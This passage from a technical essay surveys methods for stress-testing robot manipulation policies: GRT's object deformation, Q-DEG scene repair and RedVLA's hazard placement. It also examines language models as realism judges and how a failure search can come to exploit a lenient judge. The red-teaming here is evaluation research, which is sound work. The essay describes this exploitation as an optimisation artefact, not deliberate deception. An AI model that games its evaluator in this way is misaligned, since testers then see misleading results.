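The paper defines the permitted set as the physically plausible deformations of the original object. In practice, GRT approximates this set through smooth deformation and the choice of handle points. GPT-4o usually chooses these points from views of the object's four sides, with numbered points marked on its surface. In a second prompt, it ranks its own proposals by plausibility and likely effect on the policy. For a bowl, it proposed points on the rim that would widen or narrow it. The developers found its proposals unreliable for manufacturing parts such as USB connectors, for which a person can pick the points instead.

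GRT searches by creating a group of deformed objects and simulating the policy with each one from many starting positions. It keeps the objects with the lowest success rates, copies them, moves a random selection of their handle points a little further, and repeats the cycle. GRT treats the policy as a black box because it needs only the policy's success rate.

### The price of a bound on deformation

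Users of GRT can also set a budget for how far the handle points may move. If the M handle points move by d₁ to d_M, the average movement is

SS = (1/M) Σ ‖dᵢ‖

When a proposed shape exceeds the budget τ, GRT multiplies every displacement by τ/SS, where SS is the average displacement. Suppose four handle points move by 2, 4, 6 and 8 millimetres and the budget is 2 millimetres. The average is 5 millimetres, so GRT multiplies each displacement by 0.4, which gives 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2 millimetres. The object bends in the same directions, but less. Since the budget applies to the average, one point could still move 8 millimetres if the other three did not move.

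GRT reports two numbers from tests with and without the budget. The drop is the relative fall in the success rate on the worst shape found, so a drop of 76.3% takes a policy from 80% success to about 19%. Added complexity measures how much more irregular the surface becomes. At each corner of the mesh, a program adds up the angles of the triangles that meet there and subtracts the sum from 360 degrees, which gives 0 on a flat surface and 90 at the corner of a cube. The complexity is the entropy of these values over the whole mesh, which grows as the corners become more varied. Added complexity is the median increase over the ten shapes with the lowest success rates.

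| Task | Drop without budget | Drop with budget | Added complexity without budget | Added complexity with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76.3% | 58.3% | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Opening a drawer | 98.9% | 44.7% | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Inserting a plug, policy given positions | 74.0% | 60.9% | 0.096 | 0.032 |
| Inserting a plug, policy given 3D points | 71.7% | 43.4% | 0.155 | 0.044 |

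(GPT-4o chose the handle points for grasping, and people chose them in the other three rows.) In grasping, about three quarters of the drop remained under the budget, while the added complexity fell by 95%. For the drawer, both the drop and the complexity shrank by more than half. How much failure a tester gives up for plausibility seems to depend on the task, so the grasping result can't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

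The stranger shapes also caused smaller drops. When GPT-4o chose the handle points, the search on drawers added a complexity of 1.517, nearly thirty times as much as when people chose them, and the drop was 61.9% instead of 98.9%. In grasping, letting every candidate point move gave more complex shapes (0.179) and a smaller drop (71.4%) than moving only the points GPT-4o had selected. A larger space is harder to search, so a sensible limit can help find failures as well as keep them plausible.

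The measured drop tends to overstate the true one, because it comes from the worst of hundreds of shapes, each tested in a limited number of trials (64 per object in the grasping tests), and the lowest of many noisy measurements is usually below the true value. Even random displacements of the same handle points, without any optimisation, produced a drop of 65.1% in grasping. Complexity is only a rough stand-in for plausibility. Stretching a plain cylinder to ten times its length changes none of the angle sums at its corners, so its complexity would stay the same, although a bottle two metres long is hardly plausible.

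### When a learned sense of plausibility makes things worse

GRT borrows its deformation method from APAP, an earlier system for editing 3D models. APAP also has a second stage, in which an image model that has learned what objects usually look like adjusts the deformed shape. GRT tested this stage as a way to make shapes more plausible, but on 15 varied objects it made almost no visible difference and increased the time per object from 22 seconds to 10 minutes.

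The image model distorted a USB plug. The developers had covered the plug's metal connector with anchor points, which should have preserved its shape. They measured how far the connector's surface had drifted using the Chamfer distance, which compares each point on one surface with the nearest point on the other. The distance was 11.8 with the image model and 0.19 without it (both in thousandths, for an object scaled to a standard size). The adjusted plug no longer looked like a plug and would have been useless for testing insertion.

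The developers suspect that the image model was trained on few images of USB plugs. If so, learned judgements of plausibility are least reliable for specialised parts, which are common in factories but rare in photographs. A fixed rule such as "this part must not move" does not depend on how many pictures of the part exist, but someone has to know which part matters. For a plug, it is the connector, because it has to fit the socket.

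### Printed shapes

GRT printed four of its deformed shapes in plastic and tested them on real arms. The plug policy succeeded in 90% of trials with a normal plug, but in only 22.5% with one deformed plug and 55% with another, over 40 trials for each deformed plug. In simulation, its success rates on those two plugs had been 25% and 45%. On a second arm, the success rate of a policy that picks up objects fell from 80% to 30% with a deformed mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% with a deformed screwdriver, in 20 trials each.

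Several shapes were hard to print because they had holes or very thin surfaces that the printing software couldn't process reliably. Before printing, the developers split each shape into simple convex pieces, as they had already done for the simulator. A smooth deformation can therefore still produce an object that can't be manufactured without repair.

After further training on the deformed plugs in simulation, the policies inserted printed versions in 90% and 82.5% of real trials. The original policy picked up the deformed bottle and screwdriver about a third of the time. The possibility premise is therefore about as well supported as it can be for these four objects, though the results don't show whether a screwdriver like this is sold anywhere.

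### Repairing a scene to fit its instruction

More can go wrong with a whole scene than with a single object. Q-DEG, the search method of Zhao and colleagues, varies 25 numbers, ten of which give the horizontal positions of objects. If the instruction is "pick up bowl next to plate" and the search moves the bowl to the far side of the table, the instruction no longer makes sense, and the tester is at fault if the robot fails.

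Q-DEG moves such scenes back with a mixed-integer quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The program finds the scene θ′ that satisfies the conditions of the task and lies as close as possible to the proposed scene θ, which means that it minimises

‖θ′ − θ‖²

Suppose "next to" means at most 15 centimetres apart, and the search has placed the plate and the bowl 35 centimetres apart. They have to come 20 centimetres closer, and the repair minimises the sum of the squared distances the objects move. Moving only the bowl gives 20² = 400, while moving each object 10 centimetres gives 10² + 10² = 200, the smallest possible sum, so the repair moves both. The lamp, the camera and the colours stay as they were. "Quadratic" refers to the squared distances. "Mixed-integer" means that some variables can take only whole numbers, which is useful for either-or conditions, such as requiring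 one object to stand to the left or to the right of another without overlapping it.

Without a penalty for repairs, the search could keep proposing absurd scenes for the program to fix. Q-DEG therefore subtracts a repair penalty from the feedback it gives the search. With positions in metres, the penalty for the repair above is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is small next to a failure rate of 0.75. If the bowl were more than a metre from the plate, the penalty would be about 0.5, which would steer the search away from such scenes.

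The feedback also rewards novelty, as measured by the policy's embeddings. Q-DEG takes the policy's embedding at the start of each trial, compresses it to two numbers, and divides the resulting plane into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Each cell has a threshold that starts at zero. When a scene's failure rate exceeds its cell's threshold, the threshold rises by a tenth of the difference. A first scene with a failure rate of 0.75 gets a reward of 0.75 and raises the threshold to 0.075, so a second scene in that cell with the same failure rate gets 0.675. These shrinking rewards gradually move the search from one kind of failure to another. The two numbers capture only about half of the variation among the embeddings, so scenes that differ in other ways can end up in the same cell.

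The policies failed every trial in most of the scenes that Zhao and colleagues drew evenly from the permitted ranges. Q-DEG starts close to the benchmark's standard scene and moves outward from scenes it has already found, so it runs more of its trials in scenes where the policy sometimes succeeds. This made its scenes more useful for retraining π0.5, which succeeded in 81.8% of trials on Q-DEG's test scenes after learning from its own successes in Q-DEG's scenes, compared with 71.7% after learning from its successes in evenly drawn scenes.

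Repair keeps the instruction true, and Zhao and colleagues note that changes such as background colour don't need it because they don't affect what the instruction means. A turquoise table with orange reflections therefore passes unrepaired. That is fine if the tester wants to know whether the policy relies on colour, but the repair program has done nothing to make the scene realistic.

Zhao and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm before and after retraining, using two tasks that required reaching for a bowl and 20 trials per policy and task. The retrained policy moved the gripper to the right bowl more reliably, whereas the original often went to an empty spot beside it. This shows that training on generated scenes can help in reality. Zhao and colleagues did not rebuild the scenes in which the simulated policy had failed, so it is unknown from these trials whether those particular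 failures also occur on a real arm.

### Adding a hazard to an ordinary scene

The systems so far count a trial as bad when the robot doesn't finish its task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, looked instead for situations in which a robot does something dangerous, such as picking up a knife or putting a book on a lit stove. They wrote the problem as

maximise E[J_C], subject to E[J_R] ≥ δ

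J_C is the total of unsafe events in a trial, J_R is the total task reward, and δ is the minimum reward that counts as success. Requiring J_R to be at least δ is meant to ensure that the robot can still do its task in the altered scene. RedVLA keeps the instruction unchanged, adds one hazard to a normal scene, and searches over the hazard's position.

A hazardous object in a corner of the table would go unnoticed, so RedVLA first runs the policy in the normal scene and records the path of the robot's hand. It marks the places where the gripper closes, the stretches where the hand travels more than five centimetres within 20 time steps, and the spots where it keeps moving up and down. It then places the hazard in one of these regions, runs the policy again, and finds the point where the hand came closest to the hazard, or the nearest point where the gripper closed. It shifts the hazard one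 centimetre towards that point and repeats the run until the robot does the unsafe thing.

Before accepting a shift, RedVLA checks the new scene for physical faults, such as one object cutting into another or the scene collapsing. If a shift fails the check, RedVLA halves it and checks again, so one centimetre becomes half a centimetre and then a quarter. RedVLA also moves the hazard only horizontally, so the search can't leave a knife hanging in the air. The number of rejected positions rose sharply when steps were larger than five centimetres.

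Across six VLAs on simulated LIBERO tasks, the robot behaved unsafely in 64.9% of trials with OpenVLA, the weakest policy, and in 95.5% with π0.5, the best. The first placement of the hazard, before any shifting, had produced unsafe behaviour in 38.7% to 57.0% of trials, so the search raised the rate substantially. The best policy had the highest rate because RedVLA puts the hazard on the path that leads to success, and a weaker policy may never reach it. The attack rates are therefore not a ranking of how safe the six models are in ordinary use.

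RedVLA may not always meet the requirement that the task remain doable. It checks this when it first places the hazard but not during the search, on the grounds that only the hazard's position changes, so the robot's way of doing the task stays open. This is plausible for a bottle next to a bowl. But the library of hazards also includes plates placed at the target location to obstruct the task, and target objects that RedVLA moves step by step out of the arm's reach. In these scenes the task may well become impossible.

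The success rates don't show whether the task is still possible in every scene. With a hazard present, the six VLAs completed the original task in 39.1% to 62.1% of trials, averaged over ten groups of scenes, but in one group all six failed every trial. Zhang and colleagues attribute those failures to the robot turning to the hazard instead of the objects it needed, which would be a fault of the policy. A person could confirm that the task is still possible by steering the arm through one of these scenes.

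They then tested π0 and π0.5 on a real arm. In the normal scene, the robot put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl in more than 90% of trials. When the researchers laid a knife on the target object and stood cups along the arm's path, the robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

Hardly anyone would leave a knife on a pear on purpose, and a scene that needs the knife at exactly the angle that attracts the gripper is rarer still. But people do misplace knives. Someone cuts half a pear and leaves the knife on the rest while answering the door, and people lay knives across bowls at breakfast all the time. A knife near food must therefore be among the more common hazards in a kitchen with a robot. This is a good argument for the scene's plausibility, but it rests on what we know about kitchens, which is not part of RedVLA's search.

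### Possible scenes and common scenes

If the rules work, they establish much of the possibility premise. Smooth deformation and a check for overlapping objects help ensure that the scene could exist. Anchoring points on a connector and repairing object positions help keep the task doable, or at least meaningful. The rules sometimes fail, as the unprintable shapes and RedVLA's blocked targets show, but a tester can find such errors by inspecting the scene, printing the object or steering the arm.

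None of the formulas contains a term for exposure, meaning how often a scene occurs. A limit on the distance from a known scene is not a reliable substitute, although small variations are often common. A bottle with a slight dent in one particular place is close to the original but may never turn up, while another brand's bottle may be common despite having a very different shape. A two-millimetre limit would permit the dented bottle and exclude the other brand.

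RedVLA's examples vary just as much in how common they are. In one, the robot knocks over a wine bottle next to the bowl it is carrying. In another, it can't open the middle drawer because the bottom drawer is already open, and it keeps pushing with a force above 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram load. Open drawers and bottles on tables are everyday sights. A knife balanced on the edge of a bowl is less common, and a fork in a microwave that the robot then closes is probably rarer still. All four go through the same kind of check, so an engineer choosing a few problems to fix would need another source for how common each scene is.

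### Scenes the policy always fails

GRT selects the shapes with the lowest success rate, even if that rate is zero. If a gripper opens eight centimetres and the search widens a bottle from 7.5 to 8.5 centimetres, any policy using that gripper will fail. Q-DEG guards against such impossible scenes by setting a scene's score to zero if the policy fails all four trials. Zhao and colleagues also use this rule because they retrain the policy on its own successful trials, and a scene without any success provides no training data.

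The rule removes some scenes that are perfectly possible. Suppose the policy's true failure rate in a scene is p. Without the rule, the average score would be p. With probability p⁴, all four trials fail, and the rule then replaces a score of 1 by 0, so the average becomes

p − p⁴

The average score is largest when p is about 0.63. A scene in which the robot fails 90% of the time scores 0.24 on average, about the same as one in which it fails 25% of the time. In two out of three evaluations, the 90% scene scores zero, and the search treats it as if the policy had no trouble there. Q-DEG is therefore best at finding scenes where the policy is unreliable, and it tends to pass over those where the policy almost always fails.

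The effect is worst for weak policies. None of the evenly drawn scenes counted for π0-FAST, so comparing the three VLAs by the number of usable failures would make it look the most robust, when it was the least.

More trials would help with scenes that the policy can complete but rarely does. A scene with a 90% failure rate produces four failures in a row 66% of the time, but 20 in a row only 12% of the time, and simulated trials are easy to run. If the policy never succeeds, more trials won't help, and a stronger policy or a person operating the robot remotely has to attempt the task. Checking every discarded scene this way would take too long, but a tester could check a random sample to estimate what share of them can be solved.

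A scene that tests for dangerous behaviour probably doesn't need a task that can be done. In the RedVLA scenes where no VLA ever completed its task, π0.5 behaved unsafely in 96.7% of trials. Q-DEG's rule would give all of those scenes a score of zero. Even if the tasks were impossible, the danger would be real, because people will ask robots to do impossible things, and a robot that cannot open a drawer shouldn't push on it with 100 newtons. Such a scene does need to allow a safe response, and stopping is nearly always possible. A test for unsafe behaviour could therefore keep scenes with impossible tasks and count stopping as a pass.

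## Language models as judges of realism

A program can check whether a bowl overlaps a plate, but it is hard to write a rule for whether a table looks like one that people use. Some scene generators leave this to a realism judge, a language or vision-language model that answers a question about a generated scene or a picture of one. The generator drops scenes that get a bad answer. A judge is inexpensive to run and doesn't need a separate formula for each kind of fault. But developers ask their judges quite different questions, few of which are really about realism.

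### What developers ask the judge

RoboART edits pictures from a real robot's cameras, making four edits of each with an image model. A vision-language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, receives the original, the four edits and a short instruction, such as one to turn the pink mat blue. Its task is narrow: it must reason about whether any edit accurately carries out the instruction and, if so, pick the best. If none does, RoboART drops the picture.

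The critic's prompt doesn't mention realism, although the longer instructions for the image model do. For the trash can, those instructions specify a realistic object that fits seamlessly into the scene, under consistent lighting, without covering anything on the mat. Majumdar and colleagues gave the critic a shortened version because they found that it could discard many acceptable edits when it received the full instructions. In their example, the short version names the mat's new colour but omits the requirement to preserve the objects and the lighting. The critic therefore mainly checks that the edit took place. Its prompt doesn't mention the robot's other camera either, so a trash can with a different shape in each view could pass.

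*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (GRT) bends objects until a robot can no longer handle them. It uses GPT-4o to rank sets of points on the object's surface by how plausible the object would be after a search had moved those points, and by how likely the new shape is to make the policy fail. The prompt tells GPT-4o to prefer Pareto-optimal sets, meaning those that no other set beats on one criterion without losing on the other. For example, if set A rates 8 for plausibility and 5 for failure, set B rates 6 and 7, and set C rates 5 and 5, then A and B stay. C drops out because A is more plausible and just as likely to cause a failure.

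GPT-4o does this ranking before any deformed shape exists. It receives the original object, the candidate points and a short description of the intended change. The search later sets how far each point moves, so GPT-4o's judgement of plausibility is a guess about a range of possible shapes.

GRT's results suggest that GPT-4o's ranking helped more to cause failures than to keep shapes plausible. In the grasping test, points drawn at random from the same candidates reduced the success rate by 68.4% and added 0.035 to surface complexity. GPT-4o's points reduced the success rate by 76.3% but added no less complexity (0.041). For plugs, GPT-4o's points added two to three times as much complexity as points chosen by people (0.286 against 0.096 for one policy, 0.358 against 0.155 for the other). This fits the developers' observation that GPT-4o was unreliable on USB connectors, which they attributed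 to a shortage of such parts in its training data.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose scenes for safety tests. Each candidate consisted of a picture of a table and a request from a user, and Gemini kept it only if it met three conditions:

- The scene contains a hazard, such as a sharp knife, a hot object or a full glass.
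- Neither the picture nor the request is enough on its own to tell what would be safe.
- Something is ambiguous: which object the user means, where it should go, how to hold or carry it, or how to move around a person who is present.

The conditions exclude requests that are dangerous however the robot carries them out, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate filter could refuse these without running the policy. They keep cases like "close the laptop" when a pair of scissors is in the way. They suit an informative safety test, but an unrealistic scene, such as a table with a red block surrounded by eleven open knives, would probably meet them too.

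None of these criteria covers how often a scene occurs. A rubric in *Physicl Scenes* (2026), a dataset of 3D rooms made by artists, comes somewhat closer to doing so. A room gets 5 points if it looks real and lived-in, and 4 if it is realistic apart from one oddity, which the rater has to name. Raters also consider whether lamps, books and tableware appear in believable amounts. But the rubric tests whether the arrangement is sensible, so a room would lose a point for a sock on the kitchen counter, no matter how many homes have one there.

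### Tests on driving scenes

The most direct test of language models as judges of realism comes from research on self-driving cars. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) names only two representative studies that used language models to select realistic driving scenarios. One of them, *Reality Bites* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), asked three language models whether driving scenarios were realistic.

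The study used 64 scenarios from DeepScenario, an open collection, with four for each combination of four roads and four kinds of weather. Each scenario contains the self-driving car and one other vehicle. The text-only prompt described the car's intended route and the weather, and listed the position, rotation, velocity and angular velocity of both vehicles at half-second intervals. The model had to output whether the scenario was realistic.

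To test whether small changes affected the answers, Wu and colleagues made eight variants of each scenario, each raising or lowering one of the other vehicle's four values by 1% throughout. This gave 512 variants, or 576 scenarios including the originals. They replayed every variant in the simulator and checked that it still looked realistic. They then gave each scenario to each model ten times, for 5,760 requests per model.

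A 1% change can be large. In the paper's example, the other vehicle is at (−273.203, 10.208, −6.955). If these are metres and all three numbers grow by 1%, the vehicle moves 2.7 metres across the map and about ten centimetres up. The size of the change depends on the vehicle's distance from the map's origin, which has nothing to do with realism.

The study's main measure is a robustness score. Let a be the number of times, out of ten, that the model accepted the original scenario as realistic, and b the number for one variant. The score is the average of a and b, plus the smaller of the two, minus the difference between them. This simplifies to

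score = (a + b) − 1.5 |a − b|

If a model accepts the original nine times and the variant seven times, the score is 16 − 3 = 13. Scores range from −5, when the model always accepts one and never the other, to 20, when it accepts both every time.

All 576 scenarios are labeled "realistic", so a judge that accepts everything gets a perfect score without reading the prompt. A judge that tosses a coin gets 7.4 on average. The table lists these two baselines alongside the results of *Reality Bites* and a follow-up, *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The follow-up turned the method into a tool called DriveRLR and ran it on newer models with the same original scenarios.

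| Judge | Source | Accepted as realistic | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | *Reality Bites* | 79.5% | 12.59 |
| Llama2-13B | *Reality Bites* | 65.7% | 9.48 |
| Mistral-7B | *Reality Bites* | 47.0% | 5.60 |
| GPT-5 | DriveRLR | 61.3% | 10.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | DriveRLR | 79.7% | 12.37 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | DriveRLR | 73.6% | 12.90 |
| Coin toss | calculated | 50% | about 7.4 |
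| Accepts everything | calculated | 100% | 20 |

Mistral-7B did worse than chance at identifying realistic scenarios. GPT-3.5 did much better, and *Reality Bites* presents it as the most robust of the three models at this task. But the test included no unrealistic scenarios, so a model could score well simply by accepting everything. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave unrealistic scenarios to future work. The acceptance rates still show how often each model wrongly rejects a realistic scenario. If the labels are right, a tester who filtered scenes with GPT-3.5 would discard about a fifth of the realistic ones.

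GPT-5 would reject nearly two fifths of the scenarios, which is surprising for a much newer model. It was also quite consistent. If it accepted the originals about as often as the variants, the formula implies that its answers for the two differed by only about one in ten, compared with about two in ten for GPT-3.5. A judge that was guessing would probably vary more, so GPT-5 seems to have reacted to something in the scenarios. Its scores also depended heavily on the road, with 16.87 on one and 7.16 on another.

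Without independent labels, it is unclear whether GPT-5 rejected good scenarios or found real defects. A reinforcement-learning program generated the DeepScenario scenarios in a simulator, under constraints meant to keep them realistic. For example, a new vehicle must appear at a safe distance from the others.

### Agreement with people on indoor scenes

Researchers who generate 3D rooms have compared judges with people more directly. The agreement varies a lot, partly because the questions do.

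Language models do fairly well as judges when they only have to check a scene against its description. *Apples on the Table?* (2025) presents LEGO-EVAL, a judge that checks requirements one by one. Three undergraduates checked the same requirements on 100 generated scenes, 20 from each of five generators. LEGO-EVAL matched their majority vote in 72.6% to 89.8% of cases, depending on the generator, while the undergraduates agreed with one another in 80.3% of cases. RoboART's critic does the same kind of check, but a scene can match its description perfectly without being realistic.

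*Code4Scene* (2026) tested whether a vision-language judge prefers the same scenes as people when several programs build a scene from the same text. The judge agreed with 79.37% of individual human preferences, nearly as high as the 80.95% agreement among the annotators themselves. It matched the annotators' consensus on 86.90% of pairs. However, the developers had used all the human ratings while designing the judge, and they call the result an internal validation that doesn't test it on unseen prompts.

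Results were much worse for faults in the layout. In *SceneCritic* (2026), a vision-language judge agreed with people 58.82% of the time on simple rooms and 47.06% on complex ones, which the developers describe as only marginally above chance. The human annotators agreed with one another 81.60% and 91.32% of the time, respectively. In simple rooms, Gemini rated one generator 75 points above another that people had placed higher. The judge's percentages would fit as few as 17 comparisons per group (10 and 8 agreements), so they may be quite imprecise.

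The language model judge disagreed with people most about overlapping objects. It worked from rendered pictures, in which one piece of furniture can hide the place where another cuts into it. SceneCritic's program reads the positions and sizes of the objects directly, and it agreed with people on every comparison about overlap. Its overall agreement with people was 94.44% on simple rooms and 83.33% on complex ones. Its developers have an interest in the program doing well, but it makes sense that a program that has the coordinates can detect an overlap more reliably than a model looking at a picture.

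Other studies compare average scores per generator instead of scores for single scenes. A common measure is Kendall's τ, which is the number of generator pairs that the judge and people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means identical rankings. *Global-Local Monte Carlo Tree Search in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports human and model scores for five generators, which makes ten pairs. Only one pair is in opposite order, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. In *ScenePilot* (2026), people and the judge also largely agreed on semantic plausibility, but there were only three generators. A judge that ranked three generators at random would match the people's order one time in six, and the developers warn that the analysis isn't statistically conclusive.

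Agreement on averages is weaker evidence that a judge will work as a filter. A judge can misjudge a third of the rooms and still rank the generators correctly, because its mistakes cancel out over many rooms. But a filter decides about one scene at a time, so each mistake either lets through a bad scene or discards a good one.

All these tests used rooms full of furniture. For a robot arm at a table, smaller differences matter, such as whether a cup stands on a saucer or overlaps it by two millimetres. The judge in SceneCritic had trouble with overlapping furniture, so relying on a similar judge for overlapping cups would be risky.

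### When unusual scenes look unrealistic

A judge trained on text and pictures from the internet may treat whatever is rare there as unrealistic. GPT-4o's difficulties with USB connectors suggest this, as does a result from *Reality Bites*, where Llama2-13B scored 13.55 on rainy nights and 6.79 on sunny days, although every scenario in both groups was labeled "realistic". Sunshine seems no less plausible than rain, so the judge's answers must partly depend on something other than realism.

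Such a bias matters more for red teaming than for making attractive rooms, because the failures nobody has thought of are often in unusual scenes. Suppose a search has found 1,000 scenes in which a policy fails:

- 600 are impossible, for example because objects overlap or the target is out of reach.
- 360 are possible and ordinary, such as a cup near the edge of a table.
- 40 are possible but odd, such as a knife lying across a bowl of fruit.

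The judge rejects 95% of the impossible scenes and accepts 95% of the ordinary ones, but it accepts only 20% of the odd ones, because they look wrong. It keeps 380 scenes, of which 30 are impossible, 342 ordinary and 8 odd. This raises the share of possible scenes from 40% to 92%. The judge is right about 920 of the 1,000 scenes, which is better than the agreement between people in most of the studies of rooms. However, it also removes 32 of the 40 odd failures.

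An engineer who sees only the 380 remaining scenes has no reason to suspect this. Of the 620 rejected scenes, 50 are real failures (18 ordinary ones and the 32 odd ones). A person could review all the rejected scenes in a little over five hours at half a minute each, or check a random sample to estimate how many real failures they contain.

Developers might avoid part of the problem by asking separately whether a scene could exist and whether it is usual, and discarding only scenes that could not exist. The rubric in *Physicl Scenes* partly does this by making the rater name the oddity. If the rater writes "the cup floats", the developer has a reason to drop the scene, while "people don't keep knives there" is a reason to look at it more closely.

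Suppose the new question leads the judge to accept 80% of the odd scenes but also 10% of the impossible ones. It then keeps 32 odd scenes instead of 8, and 60 impossible ones instead of 30. The engineer spends perhaps half an hour on the 30 extra useless scenes but finds 24 real failures that the stricter judge would have rejected. This is worth the extra time if any of the 24 could injure someone.

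### Shared blind spots

The generator and the judge often come from the same company and may have learned from much of the same data. GPT-4o ranks its own proposals in GRT. In RoboART, the image model and the critic are both Google models, as are the image editor and the critic in the Veo study. If a generator puts the handle on the wrong side of a kettle because of an error it learned in training, a judge that learned the same error will accept the result.

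The damage depends on how much the judge's mistakes overlap with the generator's. If 20 of 100 scenes are bad and the judge misses 10% of faults at random, about two bad scenes get through. If the judge misses exactly the faults this generator tends to make, all 20 could get through, even if the judge did very well on another generator's scenes.

One way to check a model's ratings is to add a second judge from another company. *SceneDesigner3D* (2026) used Qwen3-VL from Alibaba and Gemma 4 from Google to rate seven methods for arranging rooms. Their rankings agreed well, with τ between 0.71 and 0.90 on all three datasets. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the quirks of one model, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right, since both models may have learned from similar pictures and may overlook the same overlapping objects.

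The objection is weaker where the judge's task is much easier than the generator's. Seeing that a mat is still pink is easier than turning it blue without spoiling the picture, so RoboART's critic can catch many of the image model's failures even if the two models had similar training. For physical faults, a program that computes overlaps and contacts is a better second judge than another language model, because it wasn't trained on the same pictures.

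### Searches that exploit the judge

A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary scenes can still do badly in a search for failures. In the example above, the judge accepted 30 impossible scenes. The policy fails every trial in an impossible scene, so these 30 would rank at the top if the engineer sorted the 380 remaining scenes by failure rate. If the engineer looked only at the ten worst scenes, all ten might be impossible.

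The problem gets worse if the search builds on its best results, for example by copying the 30 impossible scenes with small changes. The judge will probably accept most of the copies, because they share whatever misled it, perhaps a camera angle that hides an overlap. After a few rounds, the search may produce mainly impossible scenes that the judge accepts. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since the search keeps whatever scores well and these scenes score very well.

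Wu and colleagues propose using DriveRLR's robustness score as an objective for generating more realistic scenarios. A generator that maximised this score would search for scenarios that a language model accepts ten times out of ten, both before and after a 1% change. The easiest ones to find might be ordinary, such as two cars driving far apart on a straight road, which would reveal little about the self-driving system. Or they might be strange in a way that doesn't show in a list of coordinates. The scores in the table can't rule this out because no model has had to reject anything.

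The three robot systems largely avoid the problem because none uses its judge as the target of a long search. RoboART's critic chooses among four edits, GPT-4o in GRT gives its ranking before the search starts, and the Gemini critic in the Veo study filters a finished set. A developer who wants the judge inside the search can keep a second check outside it, such as a person or a physics program that sees the results only at the end. If the judge accepts more scenes over time while the second check accepts fewer, the search has begun to exploit the judge.

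### What a sound test of a judge needs

A test needs unrealistic scenes as well as realistic ones. They are easy to make with known labels, because a tester can lift a cup five centimetres off the table, push it into the plate or move it out of the arm's reach. Some should be hard to spot, since any judge can reject a cup on the ceiling. A single number can then combine the two kinds of answer:

J = (share of realistic scenes accepted) + (share of unrealistic scenes rejected) − 1

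J is the share of realistic scenes a judge accepts plus the share of unrealistic scenes it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts everything has a J of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a coin toss also averages 0. *Reality Bites* and DriveRLR measured only the share of realistic scenes accepted, so their results aren't enough to compute J for their six models.

The judge in the example accepted 350 of 400 possible scenes and rejected 570 of 600 impossible ones, so its J is 0.875 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.825. This high value hides the loss of the odd failures just as the overall accuracy did. A test therefore also needs a separate acceptance rate for rare scenes that certainly happened. Incident records are a natural source of such scenes. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes ASIMOV, a safety benchmark that draws partly on injury reports from hospitals.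 In driving, the survey by Zhao and colleagues covers several systems that turn accident reports into simulated scenarios. A judge that rejects a faithful reconstruction of an accident is wrong, however unlikely the accident seems.

These records can be incomplete. An injury report may mention a knife and a bowl but not their positions, so the tester has to fill in the rest and may make the scene more ordinary. If the report was on the internet, the judge may have been trained on it. The test also needs enough scenes to estimate the judge's acceptance rate precisely. If a judge accepts 20% of rare scenes in the long run, a test with 20 of them will usually show between one and seven acceptances, or 5% to 35%. With 100 scenes, the result would usually be between 12% and 28%.

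Finally, the test should compare the judge with several people on each scene and report how often the people agree with each other, so that the judge's score can be read against it. In *Code4Scene*, the judge's 79% agreement with people was close to the 81% agreement between two people. The test should also use scenes that the judge's developers have not seen, which that study did not do.

People's judgments are a good standard for whether a room looks lived-in, but they are less reliable for whether a robot can do a task, because people may not know how far its arm reaches or how wide its gripper opens. If ten raters say a task is impossible and someone then completes it by steering the arm, the label should be "possible".

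## Building test scenes from scans and video of real places

A realism judge has to decide whether an invented kitchen could be a real one. Scanning a real kitchen answers part of that question, because the scanned objects really were arranged that way. Researchers call the simulated copy a digital twin. A policy can attempt a task in the twin thousands of times, and engineers can edit the twin to make more test scenes. But software has to guess much of the copy's contents, and each edit moves the scene further from the real kitchen that made it credible.

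### From a video to a simulated scene

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that usually takes a person less than 20 minutes per scene. The user films the room for two to five minutes, with a printed board of known size in view. A program matches points across many frames to work out where the camera was for each one. The board supplies the scale, since films of a doll's kitchen and a full-sized one could otherwise give the same result.

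PolaRiS then reconstructs the room by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured disks with soft edges. Each disk has a centre, an orientation, a size, a colour and an opacity. The program renders the cloud from every known camera position and adjusts the disks to reduce the difference from the film:

Σ ‖Îᵢ − Iᵢ‖²

Iᵢ is frame i of the film, and Îᵢ is the picture rendered from the same position. Two further terms keep the disks close to smooth surfaces. The program can then render the scene from new camera positions, including the robot's moving wrist. The disks only record appearance, so PolaRiS also extracts a surface mesh, which the physics engine uses to compute contacts.

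Each object the robot handles needs its own mesh, or a cup would be stuck to the table. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, June 2026) automates this step from a single video. A vision-language model lists the objects in the first frame, a second model outlines one of them, and an image model paints over the spot where it stood. SimFoundry repeats this until the table in the image is empty. Another model generates a complete 3D object from each cut-out picture, including the back and underside, which the camera may not have shown. SimFoundry then rotates and scales each object to fit the depth that a neural network estimated from the video.

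SimFoundry also uses the vision-language model to estimate each object's mass and friction. If the object has a drawer or a door, the model proposes where the rail or hinge is and how much it resists motion. A second model rates a video of the part moving, and the first revises its proposal until the rating is high enough. PolaRiS has the user set the mass and takes friction from the simulator's default settings.

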